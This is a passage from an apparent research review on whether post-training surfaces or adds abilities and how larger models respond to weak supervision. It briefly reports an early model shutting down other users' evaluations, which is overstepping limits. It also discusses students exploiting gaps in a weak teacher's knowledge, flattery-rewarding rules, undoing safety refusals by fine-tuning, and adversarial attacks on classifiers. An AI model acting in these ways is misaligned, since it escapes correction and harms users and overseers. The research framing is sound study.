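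They compress text using the model's own predictions. A passage to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so text the model predicts well takes almost none. They also count the Python script that runs everything, but not the standard software libraries it calls. By this count, even at one bit per weight, storing the changes from fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model takes 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the maths training data.

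Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples among mid-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

Without any help, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. Most of the 4,358-bit program that takes Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% is script. The script takes up 2,832 bits if it fine-tunes on examples and 3,704 if it uses a prompt, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or 190 bytes, for the examples. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, and longer programs hardly improved on that.

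Smaller models needed much longer programs for their best scores. Olmo 3 7B's best scores were 67.6% on maths, with about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes), and 68.5% on instruction following, with 25 million. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, did not level off on maths until 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), where it scored 58.4%. That is about the size of the model itself, so the program must have been little more than a retrained copy of the model.

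After post-training, by contrast, SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on maths, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain for either it or the post-trained Olmo 3 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say post-training surfaces knowledge in this sense: it makes good performance that was already reachable after pretraining much easier to reach.

That description is fair, but it doesn't mean post-training was small. Developers used about 45 billion tokens to post-train the Olmo 3 models, and the measure no longer counts what the models learned from those tokens because it is now in the weights. As the authors point out, post-training also included training data for both tests.

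The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. The researchers trained their maths adapters on the full training set of 395,000 examples but counted only the finished adapters, so a developer who used the same method would get a short program without saving any data.

### Do larger models need fewer bits?

On maths, the larger models seem to need fewer bits. Olmo 3 7B needed over a thousand times as many bits to reach 67.6% as the 32B model needed to pass 72%. Before post-training, SmolLM3 never reached either score at any length.

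The true ratio is probably smaller. The 7B figure is for that model's best score, and the last few points before a ceiling usually add the most length. At a lower score, such as 50%, the gap might be far narrower. Both lengths are also upper limits, so a much shorter program for the 7B model may exist. The larger model's better compression also shortens its measured length without reducing the work required. SmolLM3 comes from a different developer and was trained on different data, so it is a poor comparison for judging the effect of size.

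This agrees with the example counts from Raghavendra and colleagues, where the larger Llama-3 also needed much less data to reach the same maths score. Two quite different measures therefore show the same trend for grade-school maths, though neither test involved a model's values or conduct.

The studies disagree more about definitions than about results. Raghavendra and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification because a few examples don't bring a model to its best score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes a target score. They claim only that a small program can bring a model to a good score, and leave open how much information the highest scores take. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that knowledge can count as superficial without being in the output layer. Training only the output layer of Olmo 3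 7B gave them neither short programs nor high scores, so they think Chen and colleagues failed to recover the full maths gain because of a poor adaptation method.

I find both replies reasonable, but they weaken the original claim. Zhou and colleagues had claimed that capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining. The new claim is only that a short program gets a good score on many tasks. "Short" and "good" are left undefined, so it is hard to think of a result that would refute it.

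### What reinforcement learning adds

If any kind of post-training creates new abilities, reinforcement learning is a likely candidate. Fine-tuning shows a model what to write, while reinforcement learning lets it try things nobody has shown it. In games such as Go, reinforcement learning has produced strategies beyond human play. The research on whether it adds abilities to language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

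One reason to doubt that RLVR adds much is that it tends to reinforce what the model can already do occasionally. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on unusually long training runs, filters out problems that the model always solves or always fails. Even a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries will rarely help, because a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success.

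*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Even a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training had created new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve however many times it tries.

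The trained models easily beat the base models when each had one try at a problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and usually passed them. This happened in maths, coding and maths problems with pictures, and with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

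| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 maths competition within its many attempts, and a trained version solved 19 of those same 23 and no others. A correct final number can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. For most of those that were solved, the base model had produced at least one sound solution.

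The evidence that training narrows a model's abilities is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't widen them. With 256 tries per problem, models trained with six different methods scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on those 821 problems, and the base model scored 69.1%. The clear drop came in the longer run, where 450 steps of 128 problems each went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. That heavy repetition may explain some of the drop.

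By contrast, a 7B model given supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add reasoning patterns that current reinforcement learning doesn't. They expect reinforcement learning to do more with larger training runs, better exploration and tasks where the model acts over many turns, but they tested none of these.

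Studies from 2026 have not settled this question. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models token by token. When a trained model chooses a different token from its base model, that token was usually already among the base model's top candidates, much as Lin and colleagues found for chat tuning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the weights move in a nearly straight line during training, and interprets this as a sign that training amplifies reasoning patterns that were dominant from early on rather than searching for new ones. This argument seems rather indirect to me, since a straight path through the weights could still lead to new behaviour.

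By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. It treats them as new abilities, though a better prompt might also activate them in a base model.

*KARL* (2026) tests an agent on search, the kind of long task that Yue and colleagues left as an open question. After training, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, and the paper concludes that it had gained new abilities. But sixteen attempts are too few to tell, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The single-attempt gains in *Scaling Up RL*, such as 54.8% on logic puzzles for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could also come from either new or existing abilities, since they don't show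 whether the base model would catch up with more attempts.

Researchers can interpret similar data differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model through training on grade-school maths. The share of problems it solved on a single try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share it solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge before this training, but the small rise at 256 tries would count as new ability by the test that Yue and colleagues used.

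The two are hard to separate partly because making old abilities more reliable can produce new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that it couldn't before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, which in practice is never. If training raises the success rate to 95% a step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. It is correct to say both that training sharpened the individual steps and that it added the ability to do the whole task.

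For short maths problems, the evidence favours the view that post-training surfaces abilities the model already has. For long tasks the question is still open, and the distinction may matter less there. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern at three model sizes, but they didn't measure how much training each size needed, so their work doesn't show that larger models need less.

### From ability to conduct

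Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the word "adapt" rather than "align" for fitting models to tasks, to avoid confusion with research on AI safety. This choice makes sense because most of these experiments test whether a model can produce a right answer, while alignment concerns what a model does when it could do several things.

Evidence that post-training only surfaces existing abilities doesn't show that alignment takes little training, because alignment also requires reliability. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues can reasonably credit it with the ability. But a model that does something reckless on 1% of its attempts has the same chance of doing so at least once in 256, and its good behavior on the other attempts doesn't make it safe. Reinforcement learning could provide most of a model's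 reliability without adding anything to what the model is able to do.

The new-behaviour view has a similar gap. Even if post-training does build new skills, developers might not have to teach good conduct separately for each one. A model that learns to manage servers through reinforcement learning could apply the caution it picked up from human text. An early version of Mythos Preview shut down other users' evaluations, which suggests that caution can fail to carry over to new skills, but the studies of maths and search can't show how often this happens.

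Task complexity also depends on the scoring rule. In maths the rule is simple, because answers are right or wrong. For conduct, someone has to write a rule that separates helping users from pleasing them. If the rule rewards flattery, the shortest program that scores well will be one that makes the model flatter people, and its length would measure how little information is needed to do that.

Chen and colleagues' results on harmful requests are the most relevant to alignment. They found that a shallow change was enough to make Llama-2 refuse such requests, and the change was easy to undo. Fine-tuning the chat model on data chosen to break its safety training raised the share of maximally harmful answers from 0% to 96%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed the same. The share fell to 8% when the researchers added back a correction they had saved earlier.

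Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how risky it is to publish a model's weights, by comparing the length of the shortest program for a harmful task with and without the model. If the model barely shortens the program, publishing the weights adds little danger. A more capable base model would presumably shorten it more. So if better pretraining reduces the information needed to get good behaviour from a model, it may also reduce the information needed to get dangerous help.

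## Training strong models on weak supervision

Experiments with small training sets and short prompts mostly use good examples, so they can't show whether a more capable model could also learn from bad ones. Developers may not always have good examples. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers will miss some of the faults, so some of their labels will be wrong. In 2023 a team at OpenAI studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human reviewers.

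### A small teacher and a large student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They followed the same steps on each task:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. The teacher labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
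3. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling.

A student model that only copied its teacher would get the teacher's score. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better. They expected the large model to know the task already from pretraining, so the teacher's flawed labels would only need to identify which task to do. Wentworth similarly assumes that the right concept is already prominent in the model.

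They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student beats its teacher, and they measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has closed 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

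PGR can fall while the student's accuracy rises. In a side experiment, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, labelled photographs for two newer vision models.

| Student | With correct labels | With AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 42% |

The better model classified more photographs correctly with the same labels, but more of its ability went unused. A developer with a fixed standard can judge a model by its accuracy. If accuracy rises with both the student's size and the teacher's quality, a larger student can reach the standard with a worse teacher. PGR matters more to someone who needs all of the model's knowledge, for instance to judge whether a piece of code is dangerous.

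### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on science, common sense, sentiment, ethics and other subjects, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. With plain fine-tuning, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were very weak. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Since the ceiling usually rises with student size too, the larger students' accuracy must also have been higher.

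Size mattered even more when the researchers prompted the student instead of fine-tuning it. On seven of the tasks, the prompt contained five questions with the weak teacher's imperfect answers. Small students did poorly, but the largest did about as well as with plain fine-tuning, or better.

The team then added a term to the training objective, the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. In effect, the student no longer trains towards the teacher's label alone but towards a mixture:

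target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a 30% chance that an answer is correct, the student leans towards "correct", and α is 0.75, the value for the largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training pushes the student further towards its own answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, presumably because their own answers were less reliable. The method also benefited from the researchers' balancing of the datasets, because it rounded the student's answers so that half of each batch came out as "correct".

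The results were different for chess, where the student had to find the best move in a puzzle after training on 50,000 puzzles with the teacher's answers. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and passed 40% only when teacher and student were close in size. With the teacher held fixed, PGR fell as the student grew, and the student's accuracy levelled off. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same models without any fine-tuning.

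Burns and colleagues report the confidence loss only for the language tasks. For chess they tried bootstrapping, in which the teacher trains a slightly larger model, which then labels puzzles to train the next larger one. They used two intermediate sizes between the teacher and the final student. With this method, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so bootstrapping needed more labelled puzzles in total, though models supplied the labels. It helped only a little on language tasks.

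In the third setting, the team used OpenAI's human preference data for training ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when their teachers were close to them in size. If a teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80% (invented figures), a PGR of 10% would put the student at 62%. Larger students did not clearly recover more of the gap, and bootstrapping did not improve the results.

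Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred, did raise PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Stopping the training at the best moment as well brought PGR to 30–40%, but the researchers found that moment using correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels wouldn't have.

The reward modelling result matters most for alignment, because developers use reward models to decide which behaviour to reinforce. Burns and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement learning step, so they measured how often the reward model agreed with people on ordinary replies, but not how accurately it judged replies optimised to score highly. They also treated human preferences as the correct labels, so a reward model that shared the labellers' biases would count as accurate.

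The authors list as an unsolved question why results differ between the language tasks and the reward models. Each language task may have a fairly clear right answer, of a kind the model has often seen, while a preference combines several criteria that people weigh differently. The evidence that larger models can learn from less accurate labels is good for questions like those in a school test but poor for the judgements that alignment training relies on. The authors conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

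### Whether larger students copy fewer mistakes

Students trained with plain fine-tuning agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors, even though they had more capacity to learn whatever the labels contained and were trained to imitate the teacher.

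That is encouraging for the falling-need view, but bad labels can still harm large students. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on preferences often rose at first, then started to drop well before it had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. The authors point out that a student that perfectly fits unlimited weak labels ends up with a PGR of zero. Extra data did harm here, as Wentworth's argument also implies it can.

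How much a student improves on its labels depends heavily on the kind of mistakes they contain. In one experiment, researchers built teachers whose errors the student could easily reproduce, then made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had its errors placed at random. Students trained on the teachers' labels were barely more accurate than those labels, but students trained on the second set were far more accurate than theirs. This matches the earlier distinction between random errors, which more labels can overcome, and consistent ones, which the model learns.

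The most worrying result comes from an extreme version of this test. The researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's opinion of the answer and asked for the student's. This made the teacher trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The students in the main experiments seem to have outperformed their teachers partly because they were bad at predicting their teachers' mistakes.

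Language models learn from human writing, and more capable ones predict more accurately what people will say, including their mistakes. They could do this even when the question doesn't include a human supervisor's answer. Greater capability could therefore lead a model to copy fewer errors from a small model but more from a person.

### Why the authors doubt the comparison

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be inflated because they used small models as supervisors, and large models may imitate human errors more readily than a small model's errors. A good deal of pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, but none of it teaches a large model to imitate a small one.

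They also doubt that the knowledge will always be so easy to bring out. Their models had probably been trained on questions much like those in the science dataset, along with people's answers, perhaps from forums. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out what the student had already learned. If a future model has knowledge that no person has written down, such as whether a novel piece of code is safe, that knowledge may be less prominent and harder to reach. They suspect that this problem inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, which would make the result from prompting with five examples weaker evidence.

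The image experiment partly answers them. The two vision models had learned from images without labels, so nobody had shown them the categories, yet they still did better than AlexNet. Photographs of everyday objects are an easy case, though, because the categories stand out in the images.

Another experiment suggests that training on weak labels can make a concept easier to read from a model's final layer. The researchers trained a linear classifier on correct labels to predict the right answers from the student's final layer. Its accuracy was 72% on the untouched base model and 78% after the student had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The student's final layer contained better information than its answers reflected, but the researchers needed correct labels to extract it.

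### What the mathematics allows

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved limits on how far a student can move from its teacher. Let E be a model's error, measured as the distance between its predictions and the truth, and D the remaining disagreement between teacher and student. For some positive constant C,

E(teacher) − C√D ≤ E(student) ≤ E(teacher) + C√D

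With invented values of 1 for C, 0.30 for the teacher's error and 0.04 for D, the student's error lies between 0.10 and 0.50. Training on the teacher's labels lowers D, and once D reaches 0.01, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.40. A student that fits the labels more closely therefore has less room to improve on them. The student's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger student can help only by disagreeing with the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

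A second bound concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Miscalibration is measured by M, which runs from 0 to 2, and the student's M can differ from the teacher's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−D)), or about 0.2 when D is 0.01. On yes-or-no questions, M is twice the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so at that D, if the teacher is off by 20 percentage points, the student is off by at least 10. Good conduct includes honesty about uncertainty, so this is a failing that a student can inherit from its teacher.

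The paper tests these ideas on small GPT-2 and Pythia models trained to tell harmless replies from harmful ones, varying the size of both teacher and student. Students did better with stronger teachers, as the bounds suggest. Larger models tended to be worse calibrated.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a student can have too many weak labels. In the simple linear model it studies, the student does well because it has too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, and the gain is largest at an intermediate number of labels. The paper cites experiments on language models that found the same pattern. In those experiments, extra examples from the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage, despite a large difference in capacity between the two models.

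*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains how a narrow teacher could draw out features that a student learned in pretraining. It assumes that the student has those features, so its conclusions depend on the optimists being right about pretraining and aren't evidence that they are.

### More pretraining at the same size

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which has the same lead author as the 2025 bounds, varied the amount of pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models whose developers had saved the copies during pretraining. They froze each copy, added a simple output layer and trained that layer on labels from a one-billion-parameter teacher. The tasks were to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies.

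The earliest copies learned little, and the first 15 or so of Pythia did not meaningfully outperform the teacher. Accuracy then rose above the teacher's as pretraining continued, before levelling off and fluctuating. This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that more capable models need less alignment training, because the students differ only in how much pretraining they had and the task is close to alignment. It also fits a version of the view in which the need drops once, when a model acquires the relevant concepts, and then stays about the same.

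An early copy would presumably have done badly with correct labels too. In the paper's mathematical model, a student without pretraining can't learn the task even from perfect labels. The rise in accuracy therefore shows that pretraining helps a model learn about helpfulness and harmlessness, but not that it makes the model more tolerant of mistakes in the labels.

The mathematical model treats a concept as a direction in space. Pretraining gives the student a starting direction, and weak labels improve it only if it begins close enough to the right one. The proofs guarantee success within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the type of network, while simulations succeeded from up to around 50 degrees away. Inside that region, a consistent bias in the teacher still limits how low the student's error can go, which the paper offers as the reason for the plateau. Both students had about seven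 billion parameters, so the plateau could also come from the limits of that size or of the simple output layer.

Success correlated more strongly with how easily a linear classifier could read the concept from the model than with the model's error at predicting text. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the first measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in success. So a lower error at predicting text doesn't guarantee that the concept a developer cares about has become easier to access.

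### Mistakes the teacher cannot see

PGR measures how many mistakes a student makes, but not where it makes them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where mistakes occur in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They used a weak teacher to train students to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal worked against that goal. In one version, the second signal directly rewarded harmful choices. A more realistic version added 4,000 correctly labelled examples about helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

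The paper's "deception score" is the share of a student's new mistakes that fall in cases the strong model knows and the teacher doesn't. A model counts as knowing a case if it gives the right answer with at least 75% confidence after training on correct labels. A new mistake is a test case that the student gets right without the conflict and wrong with it. If 40 out of 100 new mistakes are in cases that only the strong model knows, the score is 0.4.

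Reward models of up to 6.7 billion parameters mostly scored around 0.2 or higher, and some scored above 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. With the same teacher, larger and more capable students had higher scores, meaning worse results. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models directly on preferences, including in extra tests with models up to Llama-3 70B.

"Deception" is a strong word for this. A more capable student knows more that its teacher doesn't, so more of its mistakes will fall in that area, whatever their cause. The authors checked this with one teacher, found that the score grew faster than the area, and infer that stronger models are more prone to deceive. But the result could also arise without deception. A teacher's labels are least reliable in cases it doesn't know, so they do the least to counteract a conflicting signal, and the student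 would follow that signal there first even if it had no idea what the teacher knows.

Keeping only the teacher's correct and confident labels didn't lower the scores. This fits the more mundane explanation, since the student then gets no guidance in the cases the teacher doesn't know. The pattern was similar without conflict, but the paper calls that result ambiguous because wrong labels may also be concentrated in the cases the teacher doesn't know. Adding an intermediate model between teacher and student lowered the scores somewhat.

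The practical problem is the same whether or not the student intends anything, because someone who checks the student's work with only the teacher's knowledge will see the cases that went well.

Better filters might still make weak labels more useful. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of its labels is right, and keeps only the labels it predicts are right. Across world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the paper reports that students trained on these labels match and sometimes beat students trained on correct ones. Burns and colleagues had tried a cruder filter that kept the teacher's most confident labels, but it helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. The newer result concerns label quality, not student size, and covers only subjects with right answers. A teacher's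 internal activity may be less useful for predicting whether an appealing reply has fooled it.

A student may also gain from a weak teacher because the teacher has knowledge the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) distinguishes this complementary knowledge from elicitation, where the labels bring out what the student has already learned. Either could produce a high PGR, but only elicitation supports the idea that pretraining leaves less to teach, because complementary knowledge is new information that the labels have to supply. Models that make the same mistakes are poor supervisors for each other, however large the student is. The paper finds that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as capabilities increase, and that instruction tuning makes them even more similar.

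### Labels from the model itself

A developer could skip the weak teacher if the model can already produce the correct labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had base models label their own training data with a method called internal coherence maximization.

The method starts with a few examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels. It then picks another example, asks the model for the most likely label given all the others, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that both count as true. It keeps the change if it improves a total score, and early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The score is

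U = αP − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the rest, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Labels that all follow a single concept help to predict one another. Penalising contradictions stops the search from settling on the same label for everything.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table shows accuracy on new examples. The reference labels are the correct ones, except on the helpfulness task, where each is one human annotator's judgment.

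| Task | Reference labels | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the model's own labels were much better than any they could have given it. Training on the model's labels also worked better than training on randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy. A model seems to learn more from labels whose mistakes are consistent with how it already interprets the task.

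Wen and colleagues compared model sizes only on the claims task. Their method did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter version. The view that more capable models need less alignment training predicts this result, but the evidence comes from two model sizes and one public test whose questions the models may have seen in pretraining.

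They also tried the method in a setting closer to a product. A base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The team trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants did about equally well on average, with the first ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and coding. The judge was the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the result shows agreement with Anthropic's existing standard on single replies. The experiment didn't cover long tasks with tools or vary the size of the student.

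The term "unsupervised" is also not fully accurate, because people chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", wrote the rules about contradictions and selected the conversations. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper on methods of this kind, calls the full pipeline semi-supervised. According to the paper, the most coherent labels are the ones the pretrained model can describe in the fewest bits, so pretraining determines which concept the labels follow.

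Wen and colleagues tested the method with an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked Llama 70B to judge which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than chance because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A few human labels might have revealed the preference. Similarly, if pleasing people were a more prominent concept in a model than helping them, its labels could be coherent and still teach it to please. Wen and colleagues would keep people involved to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

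## Tests that compare models of different sizes

Several studies gave models of different sizes the same kind of alignment signal (a prompt, human feedback or practice at resisting attacks). In most of them, the larger models benefited more from it. In some other size comparisons, though, larger models agreed more readily with the user's beliefs, and bad training data changed their behaviour more.

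### Prompts and human feedback

In one of the cleaner comparisons, Askell and colleagues (2021) trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens each, so the models differed in size but hardly in training data. They then gave the models a prompt containing 14 example conversations, none of which showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. With this prompt, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at picking the more harmless reply.

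Askell and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its creators designed it so that larger models would do worse, since a better predictor of human text can also be better at predicting what people wrongly say. When Askell and colleagues trained their models to behave as if the prompt were always there, accuracy rose with size. But the prompt helped the largest models only slightly, according to figures corrected after an earlier version of the paper scored the test in a non-standard way. Examples from TruthfulQA itself worked much better as a prompt, so they doubt that the tendency to repeat misconceptions is hard to fix.

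As a side effect, the prompt also lowered the small models' scores on two coding tests but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

Contractors also made about 6,000 comparisons of the models' replies. The ratings of the prompted models rose steadily from the 197-million-parameter model to the 13-billion one, then barely changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues don't believe that the two largest models were equally good. They blame the way they set up the work, because the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If raters can't tell which of two models is better, training on their labels can't make a model more like the better one. So even if larger models need fewer labels, the raters may have to be more careful.

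*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of RLHF on models of different sizes. Small models lost a good deal of their general ability, which the authors call an "alignment tax". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. RLHF also raised the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size. The authors warn in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

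None of this measures how many human comparisons a larger model needs, though a result about the reward models comes closer. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Larger reward models judged both better at once and depended much less on the proportions of the two kinds of data. A developer with a large model can therefore be less careful about the mix, a benefit that counting examples would not show. Accuracy still rose with the size of the dataset as well as the size of the model.

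### Training models to resist attacks

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), the jailbreak study that Garriga-Alonso cites, is the most direct test of whether larger models need fewer examples. It used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

They turned each base model into a classifier by fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples of one task. Some tasks were simple, such as spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, or checking whether two passwords matched. Two harder tasks used Bai and colleagues' records of which replies people found more helpful or more harmless.

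Those two tasks show how much size helps a model learn from a fixed amount of preference data, before any attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy each model reached.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7.6M | 60.9% | 59.4% |
| Pythia 11.6B | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The largest Pythia model is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, but it did no better on helpfulness and only about nine points better on harmlessness. Disagreement among the human raters probably limits how well any model can do. Still, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with about 4% as many parameters as the largest Pythia, beat it by six points on helpfulness and came within two points of it on harmlessness. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, so better pretraining seems to have mattered more here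 than size.

Howe and colleagues then attacked the classifiers by adding a short piece of text to each input. The text was either random or found by searching for something that would change the model's answer. An attack succeeded if the model had classified the input correctly before the text was added and got it wrong afterwards, so a small model's ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks.

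Size alone didn't reliably protect the models from attacks. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. On a word-length task, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

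Next, the researchers trained the classifiers to resist attacks, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model to produce 200 new examples and added these to a pool. They trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to bring the rate down to a given level.

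This supports the claim that larger models reach a fixed standard with fewer examples, and does so over an unusually wide range of sizes. Larger models may need fewer examples partly because they start out better. Those that started ahead kept their advantage during training but didn't increase it, much as Llama-2 70B kept its lead over the 7B model when both received the URIAL prompt. But on the spam task some larger models started behind smaller ones, and the larger models still needed fewer rounds overall, so starting out better is probably not the whole explanation.

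The larger models needed more computation in total, because they use more to process each example. For instance, a hypothetical model ten times as large that needs half as many examples would still take five times as much computation to train. Whether a larger model needs less training therefore depends on whether examples or computation are scarcer. Needing fewer examples saves human work if people have to write or label each one. Here a program produced the attacks and each attacked input kept its original label, so for this kind of training a larger model needs more computation without saving any human work.

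Size also affected how well the training carried over to new attacks. When the researchers moved the added text to a slightly different place, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to a very different place, no model resisted reliably. But training against a weak attack helped small models resist a stronger one more than it helped large models.

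Attacks still improved faster than this training did at every size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, but that trend would have to continue well beyond these sizes before defence took fewer resources than attack.

### Agreement with the user

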